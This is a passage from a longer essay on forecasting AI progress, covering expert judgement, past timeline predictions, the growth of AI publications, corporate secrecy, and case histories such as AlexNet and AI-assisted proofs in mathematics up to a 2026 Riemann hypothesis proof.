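Hardwig's case for deferring to experts depends on long study making people more likely to be right. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for this to happen. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on both conditions, although Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgement and Klein for research on skilled professionals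 such as firefighters.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, because sick infants show early signs and the nurses soon learned whether they had been right. Stock pickers do not meet them, because any reliable public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price. Kahneman and Klein thought long-term political forecasting was about as hopeless as stock picking. Regularity does not require certainty, since good poker players still lose hands but their skill improves their results over many games.

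Expertise is often limited to certain tasks within a profession. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts but poor at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Success at familiar tasks can make people overconfident about unfamiliar ones, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. An AI researcher may test hundreds of changes to models and learn within days whether each one worked, but never learn whether a 20-year forecast was right.

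Where cues are weak, simple formulas tend to do better than experts because they apply the cues consistently. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology, formulas were more accurate in 63, experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. This favours extrapolating trends over relying on intuition, as long as the conditions behind the trend last.

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) looked for features of tasks that separate good expert judgement from bad. Experts did well in fields such as astronomy, chess and livestock judging, and badly in fields such as stockbroking, clinical psychology and intelligence analysis. The left column of the table below lists the features that favour experts, and the other columns apply them to two kinds of AI forecast.

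| Feature that favours experts | Date of human-level AI | Benchmark score within a year |
|---|---|---|
| The subject does not change | No | No |
| The judgement concerns things, not behaviour | Unclear | Unclear |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | No | Mostly |
| The problem is fairly predictable | No | Partly |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | No | Yes |
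| Feedback is available | No | Yes |
| Objective analysis is possible | Little | Yes |
| The problem divides into parts | Partly | Partly |
| Decision aids are common | No | Some |

On this reading, experts could become good at forecasting benchmark results but remain poor at predicting timelines. Experiments can measure how well researchers predict results in their own areas.

### Past predictions of human-level AI

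Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, applied a list like Shanteau's to AI timelines. The only clear advantage they found for forecasters was that people expect and allow errors. Forecasters had no feedback because nobody had built human-level AI. Many also did not use the available remedies, such as dividing the problem into parts or making shorter-term predictions they could check.

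They also distinguished progress that comes from steady work from progress that requires new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long steady work will take, but it is much harder to estimate when new ideas will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. Because it had gone unsolved for so long, they thought a proof was probably not close. Mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, but if human-level AI requires new ideas, forecasters may not know what those ideas are or how many are missing.

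Armstrong and Sotala then examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single date. Gaps of 50 years between predictions were common, so many of them must be badly wrong. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which gives little support to the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.

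The paper's best-known claim, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, for instance, a model or a philosophical argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

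When researchers sorted the same data by profession, they found clear differences. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median dates for predictions made since 2000. Armstrong's new analysis, which Grace published with the correction, gives the share of predicted dates that were 10 to 25 years ahead.

| Group | Median date | 10 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% |
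| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% |

These differences don't show which group is right. AGI researchers may know more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose that career. AI Impacts notes that such self-selection would make a field's members too optimistic even if the errors in people's original judgements were random.

The tendency to put AI about 20 years away remained after the correction, except among people outside AI and futurism. This tendency is not necessarily irrational, even though early predictors who said 20 years were wrong. If human-level AI depends on a breakthrough with a 3.4% chance of happening each year, the median remaining wait is about 20 years, however long people have already waited. A forecaster who repeats "20 years" every decade may therefore be describing such a process correctly, or may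 have learned nothing.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used case studies of well-known predictions and again found that experts were overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. Without the comparison between experts and non-experts, the case against expert timelines now rests on such examples, the wide disagreement between predictions and the features of the task.

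### Why a thousand experts may be worth two

An obvious response to unreliable experts is to ask many of them and take the average. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each expert's typical error (the standard deviation) is σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of n experts has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as more experts join, but the first does not. With individual errors of 10 years, the results are as follows.

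| Number of experts | Error if ρ = 0 | Error if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 7.1 years | 8.7 years |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 7.4 years |
| 100 | 1.0 years | 7.1 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 years | 7.1 years |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 1,000 forecasts leaves an error of about 7 years, the same as averaging two forecasts whose errors are independent. A large survey can therefore measure the average opinion in a field precisely and still give a date that is wrong by many years.

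The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody can measure the real figure for AGI timelines before AGI arrives. But it is probably positive, because AI researchers read many of the same papers, defer to the same colleagues and may have chosen the field for similar reasons.

In this situation, adding a different kind of forecaster helps more than adding more experts. Going from 10 experts to 1,000 reduces the error by about four months. Adding one outsider who is no more accurate than a single expert, but whose errors are independent of the experts' errors, reduces the error from 7.1 years to 5.8 if the outsider's forecast gets a third of the weight.

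### Pooling knowledge instead of forecasts

Narrow specialists may still be able to predict AI progress together if they share what they know and not just their forecasts. In the earlier calculation with five independent inputs to AI progress, knowing one input exactly reduced the error in the date only from 2.2 years to 2. Suppose each of five specialists knows a different input exactly and has only rough estimates of the other four. Averaging their forecasts reduces the error only to about 1.8 years, because any two specialists rely on rough estimates of the same three inputs. But if each specialist reports the value of the input they know, multiplying the five values together eliminates the error.

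Real specialists don't know their inputs exactly, and somebody has to know how the inputs combine. The fish oil case suggests that combining them can be the hardest step. Even so, asking a chip designer about future chips and an algorithm researcher about future algorithms should be more useful than asking both when AGI will arrive. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, similarly recommends breaking a forecast into parts and then combining the estimates.

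Deep knowledge of a subject also seems to help individual forecasters. In Dan Luu's review of past futurists, the more accurate predictors had such knowledge and tended to learn from their mistakes. The poor predictors, as Luu describes them in the passage Sempere quotes, applied one or two big ideas, such as Moore's law or environmental collapse, to subjects they understood only superficially. They generally did badly even when the big idea was correct, and they seldom examined their past mistakes. The review cannot show how much deep knowledge and learning from mistakes each contributed, because the accurate predictors had both.

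Deep knowledge of a field isn't always enough to predict its progress, as computer chess shows. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 participants guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. MIRI reports that one correctly chose 1997, 13 guessed too early, and 29 guessed too late or said never. Eleven chose 2010 or later. In 1990, Kurzweil came very close to the right year by extending the trend in chess programs' ratings, a method Russell and Norvig also used. The participants knew computer chess better than almost anyone, but most would have done better to rely on the published ratings.

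## Publication records: how much research there is to follow

The computer chess forecasters needed only one series of published ratings. AI as a whole has no such series, and the literature that might be relevant to a forecast is enormous. Publication counts measure its size in papers rather than results, and they leave out research that companies don't publish.

### Counting papers

*Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) analyses monthly submissions to arXiv, where most AI researchers post preprints (papers made public before peer review). The analysis fits a trend to the logarithm of the monthly count, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. It adjusts for the calendar month and the number of weekdays, since submissions follow the academic year and the working week. It then searches for dates at which a change in the growth rate improves the fit enough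 to justify the extra complexity. Claude Opus 5.5 did the analysis and wrote the first draft under Contaldi's direction in about 3.75 hours. Contaldi thinks the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

Between January 2022 and November 2025, the number of computer science papers grew by 24% a year, fast enough to double in a little over three years. The number in all other fields grew by 8% a year. In arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, the number grew by 47% a year, which doubles it in less than two years. In September 2026 arXiv received 19,618 computer science papers, including 6,008 in cs.AI and 5,730 in the machine learning category, cs.LG.

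Adding these category counts would count some papers more than once, because authors often list one paper in several categories. The overlap also makes the 47% growth in cs.AI hard to interpret. The machine learning category grew by only 18% a year over the same period, so part of the growth in cs.AI may come from authors adding that label to papers they would once have listed only in other categories.

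arXiv's total reached a record 40,363 in September 2026, but the surge behind it lies mainly outside AI. From December 2025, papers without a computer science listing ran 17% above their earlier trend. Mathematics papers more than doubled in a year, from 3,945 to 8,203. Computer science ran only about 5% above trend, and cs.AI slightly below it. AI papers were still multiplying quickly, with cs.AI up 43% on the year before, but they had been doing so already. Contaldi links the surge to AI agents that can carry out long research tasks, because it began soon after their release and was strongest in fields where researchers can do everything at a desk.

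### What one person can read

A forecaster who read one paper on each of the 22 working days in September 2026 would have read about 0.1% of that month's computer science papers, or 0.4% of the machine learning category. Reading the whole machine learning category would have meant 260 papers every working day. Reading only the abstracts, at a minute each, would have taken more than four hours a day.

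In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) counted about 3.8 AI preprints an hour on arXiv in 2019, over 148 times the rate in 1994. That implies roughly 225 preprints in 1994, which one person could have finished by reading one per working day, although most AI research appeared elsewhere at the time. In 2019 the same reader would have covered less than 1%. Individuals have therefore been unable to read most of the research for years, and going from missing 99% of it to missing 99.6% probably makes little difference to a forecast.

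Conference submissions have grown as fast. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 9,122 papers in 2021, 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. ICLR, another of the largest, looks set to receive more than 60,000 for 2027. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that AAAI received more than 30,000 for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Some work appears in more than one of these totals because authors resubmit rejected papers to the next conference.

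AI researchers as a group can still read the field's papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) puts submissions to the ICML conference in 2026 at 24,661, from 76,159 authors, or about three potential readers per paper. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that ICLR's reviewer list grew from 8,950 to 18,325 between 2024 and 2025, while submissions rose by 60%. A longer list may include less experienced people, and ICLR's organisers say that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough qualified reviewers. A team of forecasters could still divide up the reading, but they would then have the same difficulty as specialists in combining what each had learned.

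### Harder papers and too many summaries

Individual papers may also have become harder to understand. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) examined 24,772 NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024. Over that period, the conference grew from fewer than 100 accepted papers a year to about 4,500. The abstracts' average score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length that gives easier text a higher score, fell from about 24 to 13. Acronyms in titles became ten times as common, and about 89% of the acronyms appeared fewer than ten times across the collection, so learning one seldom helps with the next paper. The average reference list grew from about 11 entries to 61 in 2022, then shrank to 55 by 2024.

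It is uncertain how much harder this makes the reading. The formula penalises long technical words that specialists know well, and when Rangarajan and Krishnan asked six language models to judge the same abstracts, the models rated readability as roughly constant until 2022 and slightly better afterwards. The vocabulary is probably a problem mostly for people from other subfields, who don't know it.

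Those readers would normally turn to survey papers, which summarise a topic. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) searched arXiv's computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 for titles containing words such as "survey", "review" or "overview". They found 10,063, or about eight for every working day. When the Model Context Protocol, a method for connecting AI models to other software, became popular, at least five reviews of it appeared in about a month. The search will have caught some papers that are not surveys, but there are clearly more surveys than anyone could read.

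Many surveys repeat one another. In a sample of ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic, Lin and colleagues found that any two shared about 60–70% of their references. A forecaster therefore misses little by reading one good survey instead of ten, but can't treat agreement among the ten as independent confirmation. Lin and colleagues suspect that language models wrote many of these papers. The Decoder reports that arXiv now accepts computer science surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. This policy may also have lowered Contaldi's counts for the AI categories.

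Machine-written text has spread to other kinds of paper. The 2026 NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view, required authors to write the text themselves. The organisers ran a commercial AI detector on the submissions, and it flagged every passage in 28% of them, up from 8% in 2025. The result depends on the settings, since the detector flagged every passage in only 2% when it checked shorter passages. The organisers allowed for this and rejected 178 papers, 18% of the total, without review. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv may suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist.

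ICLR's organisers complain of "paper-shaped objects" whose authors cannot verify the claims in them. If such papers make up much of the recent growth, the counts overstate how much new knowledge the literature contains, and that knowledge is harder to find. But machine-written papers can still have value, as Contaldi's own analysis shows.

### Does a flood of papers bury new ideas?

A large literature may also affect which ideas researchers notice. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, propose two ways this could happen. Overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so they tend to pass over unfamiliar ideas. When many new ideas appear at once, they compete for attention, and none gets enough to spread through the field.

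Chu and Evans studied how citation patterns change as fields publish more papers, using 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, while the share of the least-cited half fell from about 44% to just over 20%. The ranking of the 50 most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next year's was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

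A new paper was less likely to reach the top 0.1% most cited in a large field. Those that did took a median of nine years in a field of 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field of 100,000. Chu and Evans infer that successful papers in large fields no longer gain citations gradually through readers finding them in other papers' references.

These are correlations, and fields get older as they grow. Researchers in a mature field might cite the same papers every year because they have found good foundations. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, therefore compared the effects of size and time. A tenfold increase in a field's annual output raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They also found that the same electrical engineers cited leading papers more often when their field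 was larger, so a new generation with different habits cannot explain the whole change. Size probably matters, but Chu and Evans accept that they cannot rule out the field's maturity as the explanation.

Some of the pattern may be an artefact of counting. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) points out that if each paper cites a fixed number of others, citations become more concentrated as the literature grows, even when authors choose references at random. Chu and Evans also reported that the share of "disruptive" papers fell from 49% in small fields to 13% in the largest. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that longer reference lists distort this measure. The measure would be especially unreliable in machine learning, because reference lists at NeurIPS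 have grown about fivefold.

CitCounts do not measure progress either. Chu and Evans note that the same article has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, though the field has kept advancing. Articles on widely used methods gain citations automatically as a field grows. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) considers this alternative explanation but rejects it for physics, because the most-cited papers in a leading applied physics journal do not describe methods.

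The data end in 2014, before most of the growth in AI research, and later evidence does not suggest that the field is stuck on old papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the work cited in industry-funded papers became more recent between 2018 and 2022, with an average age of about five years by 2022. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), the average time for leading computer vision papers to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400. This may exaggerate the fall, because slower recent papers may not have reached 100 citations yet. But Chu and Evans also found a few papers rising very quickly in large fields, so this evidence doesn't settle whether good ideas in AI go unnoticed. If they do, a forecaster who reads only widely cited papers will miss them.

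### Is a small, well-chosen set enough?

An obvious objection is that most papers don't matter. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite researchers who identified 2,212 studies on using machine learning to detect or assess COVID-19, examined the 62 most promising, and found no model of any clinical use. Someone forecasting medical AI could have skipped nearly all of these studies. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast forward to 2027 mainly because of one estimate from METR, not a wide reading of the literature.

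The table shows how long each reading list would take at one paper per working day, or 250 a year. The NeurIPS rows apply the conference's 2025 selection rates to its 2026 submissions.

| Reading list | Papers | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv computer science, September 2026 | 19,618 | 78 years |
| Computer science surveys, 2020–2024 | 10,063 | 40 years |
| NeurIPS 2026, accepted papers | about 7,500 | 30 years |
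| arXiv machine learning, September 2026 | 5,730 | 23 years |
| NeurIPS 2026, papers chosen for special attention | about 980 | 4 years |
| Best 0.1% of arXiv computer science, September 2026 | about 20 | 1 month |

Only the last list is manageable, and compiling it requires knowing immediately which papers are the best. Citations accumulate too slowly for this. A forecaster who waited for a leading computer vision paper to reach 100 citations would read it more than a year after publication. Conferences select papers sooner, but their reviewers often disagree about which to accept. AI systems that read large numbers of papers might filter them better, though they too would have to recognise important papers early.

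Importance may also be less concentrated than the reply implies. Even in the largest engineering field that Chu and Evans studied, 83% of citations went to papers outside the top 1%. A filter may also remove papers that matter only in combination with others. For example, a short list of important work on Raynaud's disease would not have included the articles on fish oil that Swanson connected with the disease.

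Whether a forecaster can rely on a small set of papers depends on the forecast. A few reports on the leading systems may be enough to predict next year's benchmark scores, but not a new kind of ability, because the forecaster may not know which subfield it will come from. The volume of research then makes forecasting harder, mostly because the right papers are difficult to find.

### What the public record leaves out

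Even someone who read every published paper would get a distorted picture of the research. Karl and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers seldom publish failures, because reviewers favour methods that beat the best existing result. If 20 teams try an idea and one succeeds by luck, readers may see only the success. The idea then looks more promising than it is, which would tend to lead forecasters to expect progress too soon.

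Companies create the opposite problem when they keep successful work secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training compute. Costa found that most closed systems have no public estimate of training compute, which suggests that such secrecy is common. A company's best methods are valuable partly because competitors don't have them, so the most important results may be the least likely to appear on arXiv.

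Delayed publication can mislead forecasters about the rate of progress as well as its timing. If companies always released results six months late, forecasters extending the public trend would date every milestone six months too late but get the rate right. If the delay grew by three months each year, the public would see only nine months of progress in every twelve. Forecasters would then underestimate the rate by a quarter, and their dates would be further off the further ahead they looked.

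In late 2026 two companies let outsiders see some of this work. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. The company may insist on narrow redactions but cannot block their reports. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI described its arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

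These arrangements could give forecasters facts that they could not find in published work, such as how capable an unreleased system is or how much AI speeds up a company's research. They are less likely to reveal the methods behind the progress, which companies have the strongest reasons to redact. Few people have this access. METR is involved at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so forecasters who cite separate reports on the two companies may be relying on the same organisation's judgement.

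## Case histories: how separate lines of AI research combined

Counting papers doesn't reveal the effect of combining results from different subfields. The best-known example of this effect in AI is the sudden improvement in image recognition in 2012.

### Image recognition in 2012

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in a contest to name the objects in photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet drew on the work of three communities. A fairly small group of researchers had worked on such networks since the 1980s. The network was trained on graphics chips that Nvidia had developed mainly for video games. Its 1.2 million training images came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues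 had built by paying people online to label photographs.

Neural networks, large sets of labelled images and fast graphics chips were all public by 2010, and in 2011 a Swiss team won smaller contests with neural networks trained on graphics chips. But someone who followed only computer vision had mostly seen neural networks lose to other methods. Those networks had usually been trained with few labelled images and on slow chips, so their record was a poor guide to what they could do with more images and faster chips.

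### Five lines of work behind AI mathematics

AI's progress in mathematics drew on more lines of research. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in 2021 an OpenAI system scored 55% on a test of simple word problems, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. Five years later, a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The starting point was language model training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Google developed it for language in general, but the text included mathematics and computer code, so the models learned from material in every branch of mathematics. They also made frequent mistakes, and one mistake can ruin a proof. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get a 100-step argument right 37% of the time and a 1,000-step argument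 almost never.

Reinforcement learning helped to reduce these errors. Researchers had developed it largely on games and robots, but it suits mathematics because a program can check many answers. A model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, and a success rate of 1% still gives about ten good examples per thousand attempts. But a model that never succeeds has no good examples to learn from, so reinforcement learning was of little use on hard problems until language models could sometimes solve them.

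Developers also let models reason for longer before answering, so the models could try ideas, notice mistakes and start again. A model that catches nine in ten of its mistakes would get the 1,000-step argument right 37% of the time. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck estimates that in two years models went from imitating minutes of a student's thinking to imitating days of it.

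Proof checkers came from another community. Microsoft developed the best-known one, Lean, in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A mathematician writes a proof as code, and a small program checks every step against basic logical rules. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to take a team of volunteers. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, credits the mathematician Terence Tao with making Lean popular through one such project. Language models that could write code made the translation much faster. Lean also let the models' developers check whole proofs automatically during training, whereas much of the earlier training could check only final answers.

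The most recent addition was teams of agents, which are models that use other software to carry out long tasks. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one that is correct. Without an automatic checker, somebody would then have to find it among hundreds of wrong ones.

### From olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

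The combined methods first succeeded in competitions. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, mainly with a system trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason*, Tao said that this came earlier than expected, but that the comparison with students was unequal because an AI system can work like a crowd of solvers. The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) notes that every model failed the hardest problem in 2025. In July 2026 several systems got a perfect score.

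Some early successes on research problems resembled Swanson's fish oil discovery. Bubeck recalls in The Decoder that OpenAI's models found solutions, mostly by searching the literature, to ten problems still marked as open on a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Many people wrongly took his announcement to mean that the proofs were new. New proofs soon followed. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes one that used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual methods.

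Progress then became much faster. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem to be solved by a language model. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems, with Lean proofs. An unreleased model called Astra found the solutions, and finding all ten would have cost a customer about $2,000 in computing, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September OpenAI's agents resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems worth $1 million each. In October the company released 706 results at once.

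On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He worked with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. His account, in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, begins with Sergei Stepanov, who proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics in 1969. Stepanov used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge says Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

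The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Nobody could have read it all, but Lean experts confirmed it by computer within a day. Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of its file, so the experts also needed a correct version of the hypothesis in Lean. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already added one to Lean's public library. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's statement matched it. An AI forecaster in early 2025 would have had little reason to read Loeffler and Stoll's paper, yet their work helped experts confirm so quickly that a 167-year-old problem had been solved.

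### Who could have foreseen it

Tao, a leading mathematician who used Lean and experimented with language models, was as well placed as anyone to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that in October 2026 he still suggested people and AI might prove it by 2050. Earlier that year he had explained that a proof would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. That was a reasonable judgement of the problem, but the date also depended on how fast AI was getting better at finding either.

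In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had not expected to see even the weaker statement proved in his lifetime. He told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that the proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. So mathematicians who knew those ideas had much of the material for the proof and still did not expect one.

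Many people who followed AI more closely than number theory were also wrong. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that initial training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents would all keep driving progress through 2028. These are four of the five lines of work behind AI mathematics. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits having given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize standard by the end of 2027. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for this. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance, though a single correct prediction may be luck.

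Tao and Todd each knew several of the relevant lines of work, but they underestimated how much those lines would strengthen one another, which they couldn't have learned from any paper in advance. Their errors are therefore better evidence that interdependence makes progress hard to predict than that narrow specialisation does.

There were many public signs, including the olympiad medals. For October 2025 alone, the timeline of Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists a new company and a new product for AI mathematics, and an Erdős problem resolved with a Lean proof written largely by AI. Still, a forecaster might have learned more by giving existing models open problems than by reading about the models. After OpenAI announced Astra's results, two publicly available models proved one of the ten, the existence of a kind of infinite group called non-sofic, although the announcement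 had helped by showing which problems were worth trying.

Other signs were private. Outsiders could not test Astra or Alpöge's version of Claude because neither had been released. Understanding AI also reports that, months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown some mathematicians a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, the 2050 forecast was far too late even for people working without AI, so underestimating AI explains only part of the error.

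AI progress in other areas was less surprising than in mathematics. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence gave forecasts for that year in five areas. By mid-August progress was clearly ahead of the forecasts in mathematics and somewhat ahead in computer games. Video and practical organisation were roughly on schedule, and AI still showed no sign of being able to organise a wedding. Combining these methods seems to help most where a computer can check the result, so a forecaster who had brought every prediction forward by as much as the one for mathematics would have expected too much progress in other areas.

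### Measuring advances singly and together

Outsiders can't tell how much each line of work contributed to AI mathematics, because companies have not published experiments that remove one advance at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments on older advances in language model training. It measures each advance by how much computing power the advance saves. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power has a gain of 10.

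Gundlach and colleagues began with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and changed one component at a time. Most of the changes produced less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to transformers from an older type of network called an LSTM, gave a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but the gain was only 7.9-fold when the researchers tested everything together. A forecaster who multiplied the gains reported in separate papers would therefore have overestimated the total almost threefold, probably because some of the methods fix the same weaknesses.

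Transformers and computing power, by contrast, strengthened each other. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They then measured how the error above an estimated unavoidable minimum fell as computing, C, increased:

transformer error ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM error ∝ C^(−0.067)

These curves imply that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.28, since 1 − 0.067/0.093 is about 0.28, so it almost doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. The gain was about 8 at the small end of the experiments and, by extrapolation, 77 at the scale of leading models in 2017. The table gives the extrapolated gains at the scale of 2023.

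| Advance | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 |
| Dividing computing better between model size and data | 3.7 |
| All other advances counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

An earlier study by Ho and colleagues, based on the performance of hundreds of models, had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. The new total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which may come from better data or from many small advances that Gundlach and colleagues did not count. The new total is also very uncertain, because the experiments were run at a much smaller scale than the models of 2023. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can move the total to between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at the small end.

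A single figure for algorithmic progress is misleading, partly because the gain depends so much on scale. For a developer using 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law. The figure also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same added technique, which halves the computing needed. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but is always twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63% might expect new algorithms to keep arriving when developers were only building larger versions of the same model.

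An advance that will matter at large scale may look unimportant in a small experiment, or even make performance worse. An algorithm specialist could therefore read the paper describing it, repeat the experiment correctly and still dismiss the method. It would help to know how much computing power developers will buy, but few algorithm specialists study that.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the dependence on scale. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large models because computing power was growing. If so, a shortage of computing power might lead them to methods that suit smaller models, and progress would slow less than the experiments suggest. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which were central to the advances in mathematics.

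### Predicting which ideas researchers will combine

If advances come from combining ideas, software might predict the next combinations from past papers. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues tested this on AI research in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022, published in a journal in 2023). They extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of about 143,000 arXiv papers published between 1992 and 2020. They linked two concepts if they appeared together in a title or abstract, which gave nearly 18 million links. Ten methods then ranked 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to become linked within one, three or five years.

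Krenn and colleagues scored each ranking by the chance that it placed a randomly chosen pair that became linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best methods scored about 0.93, and above 0.99 for pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers.

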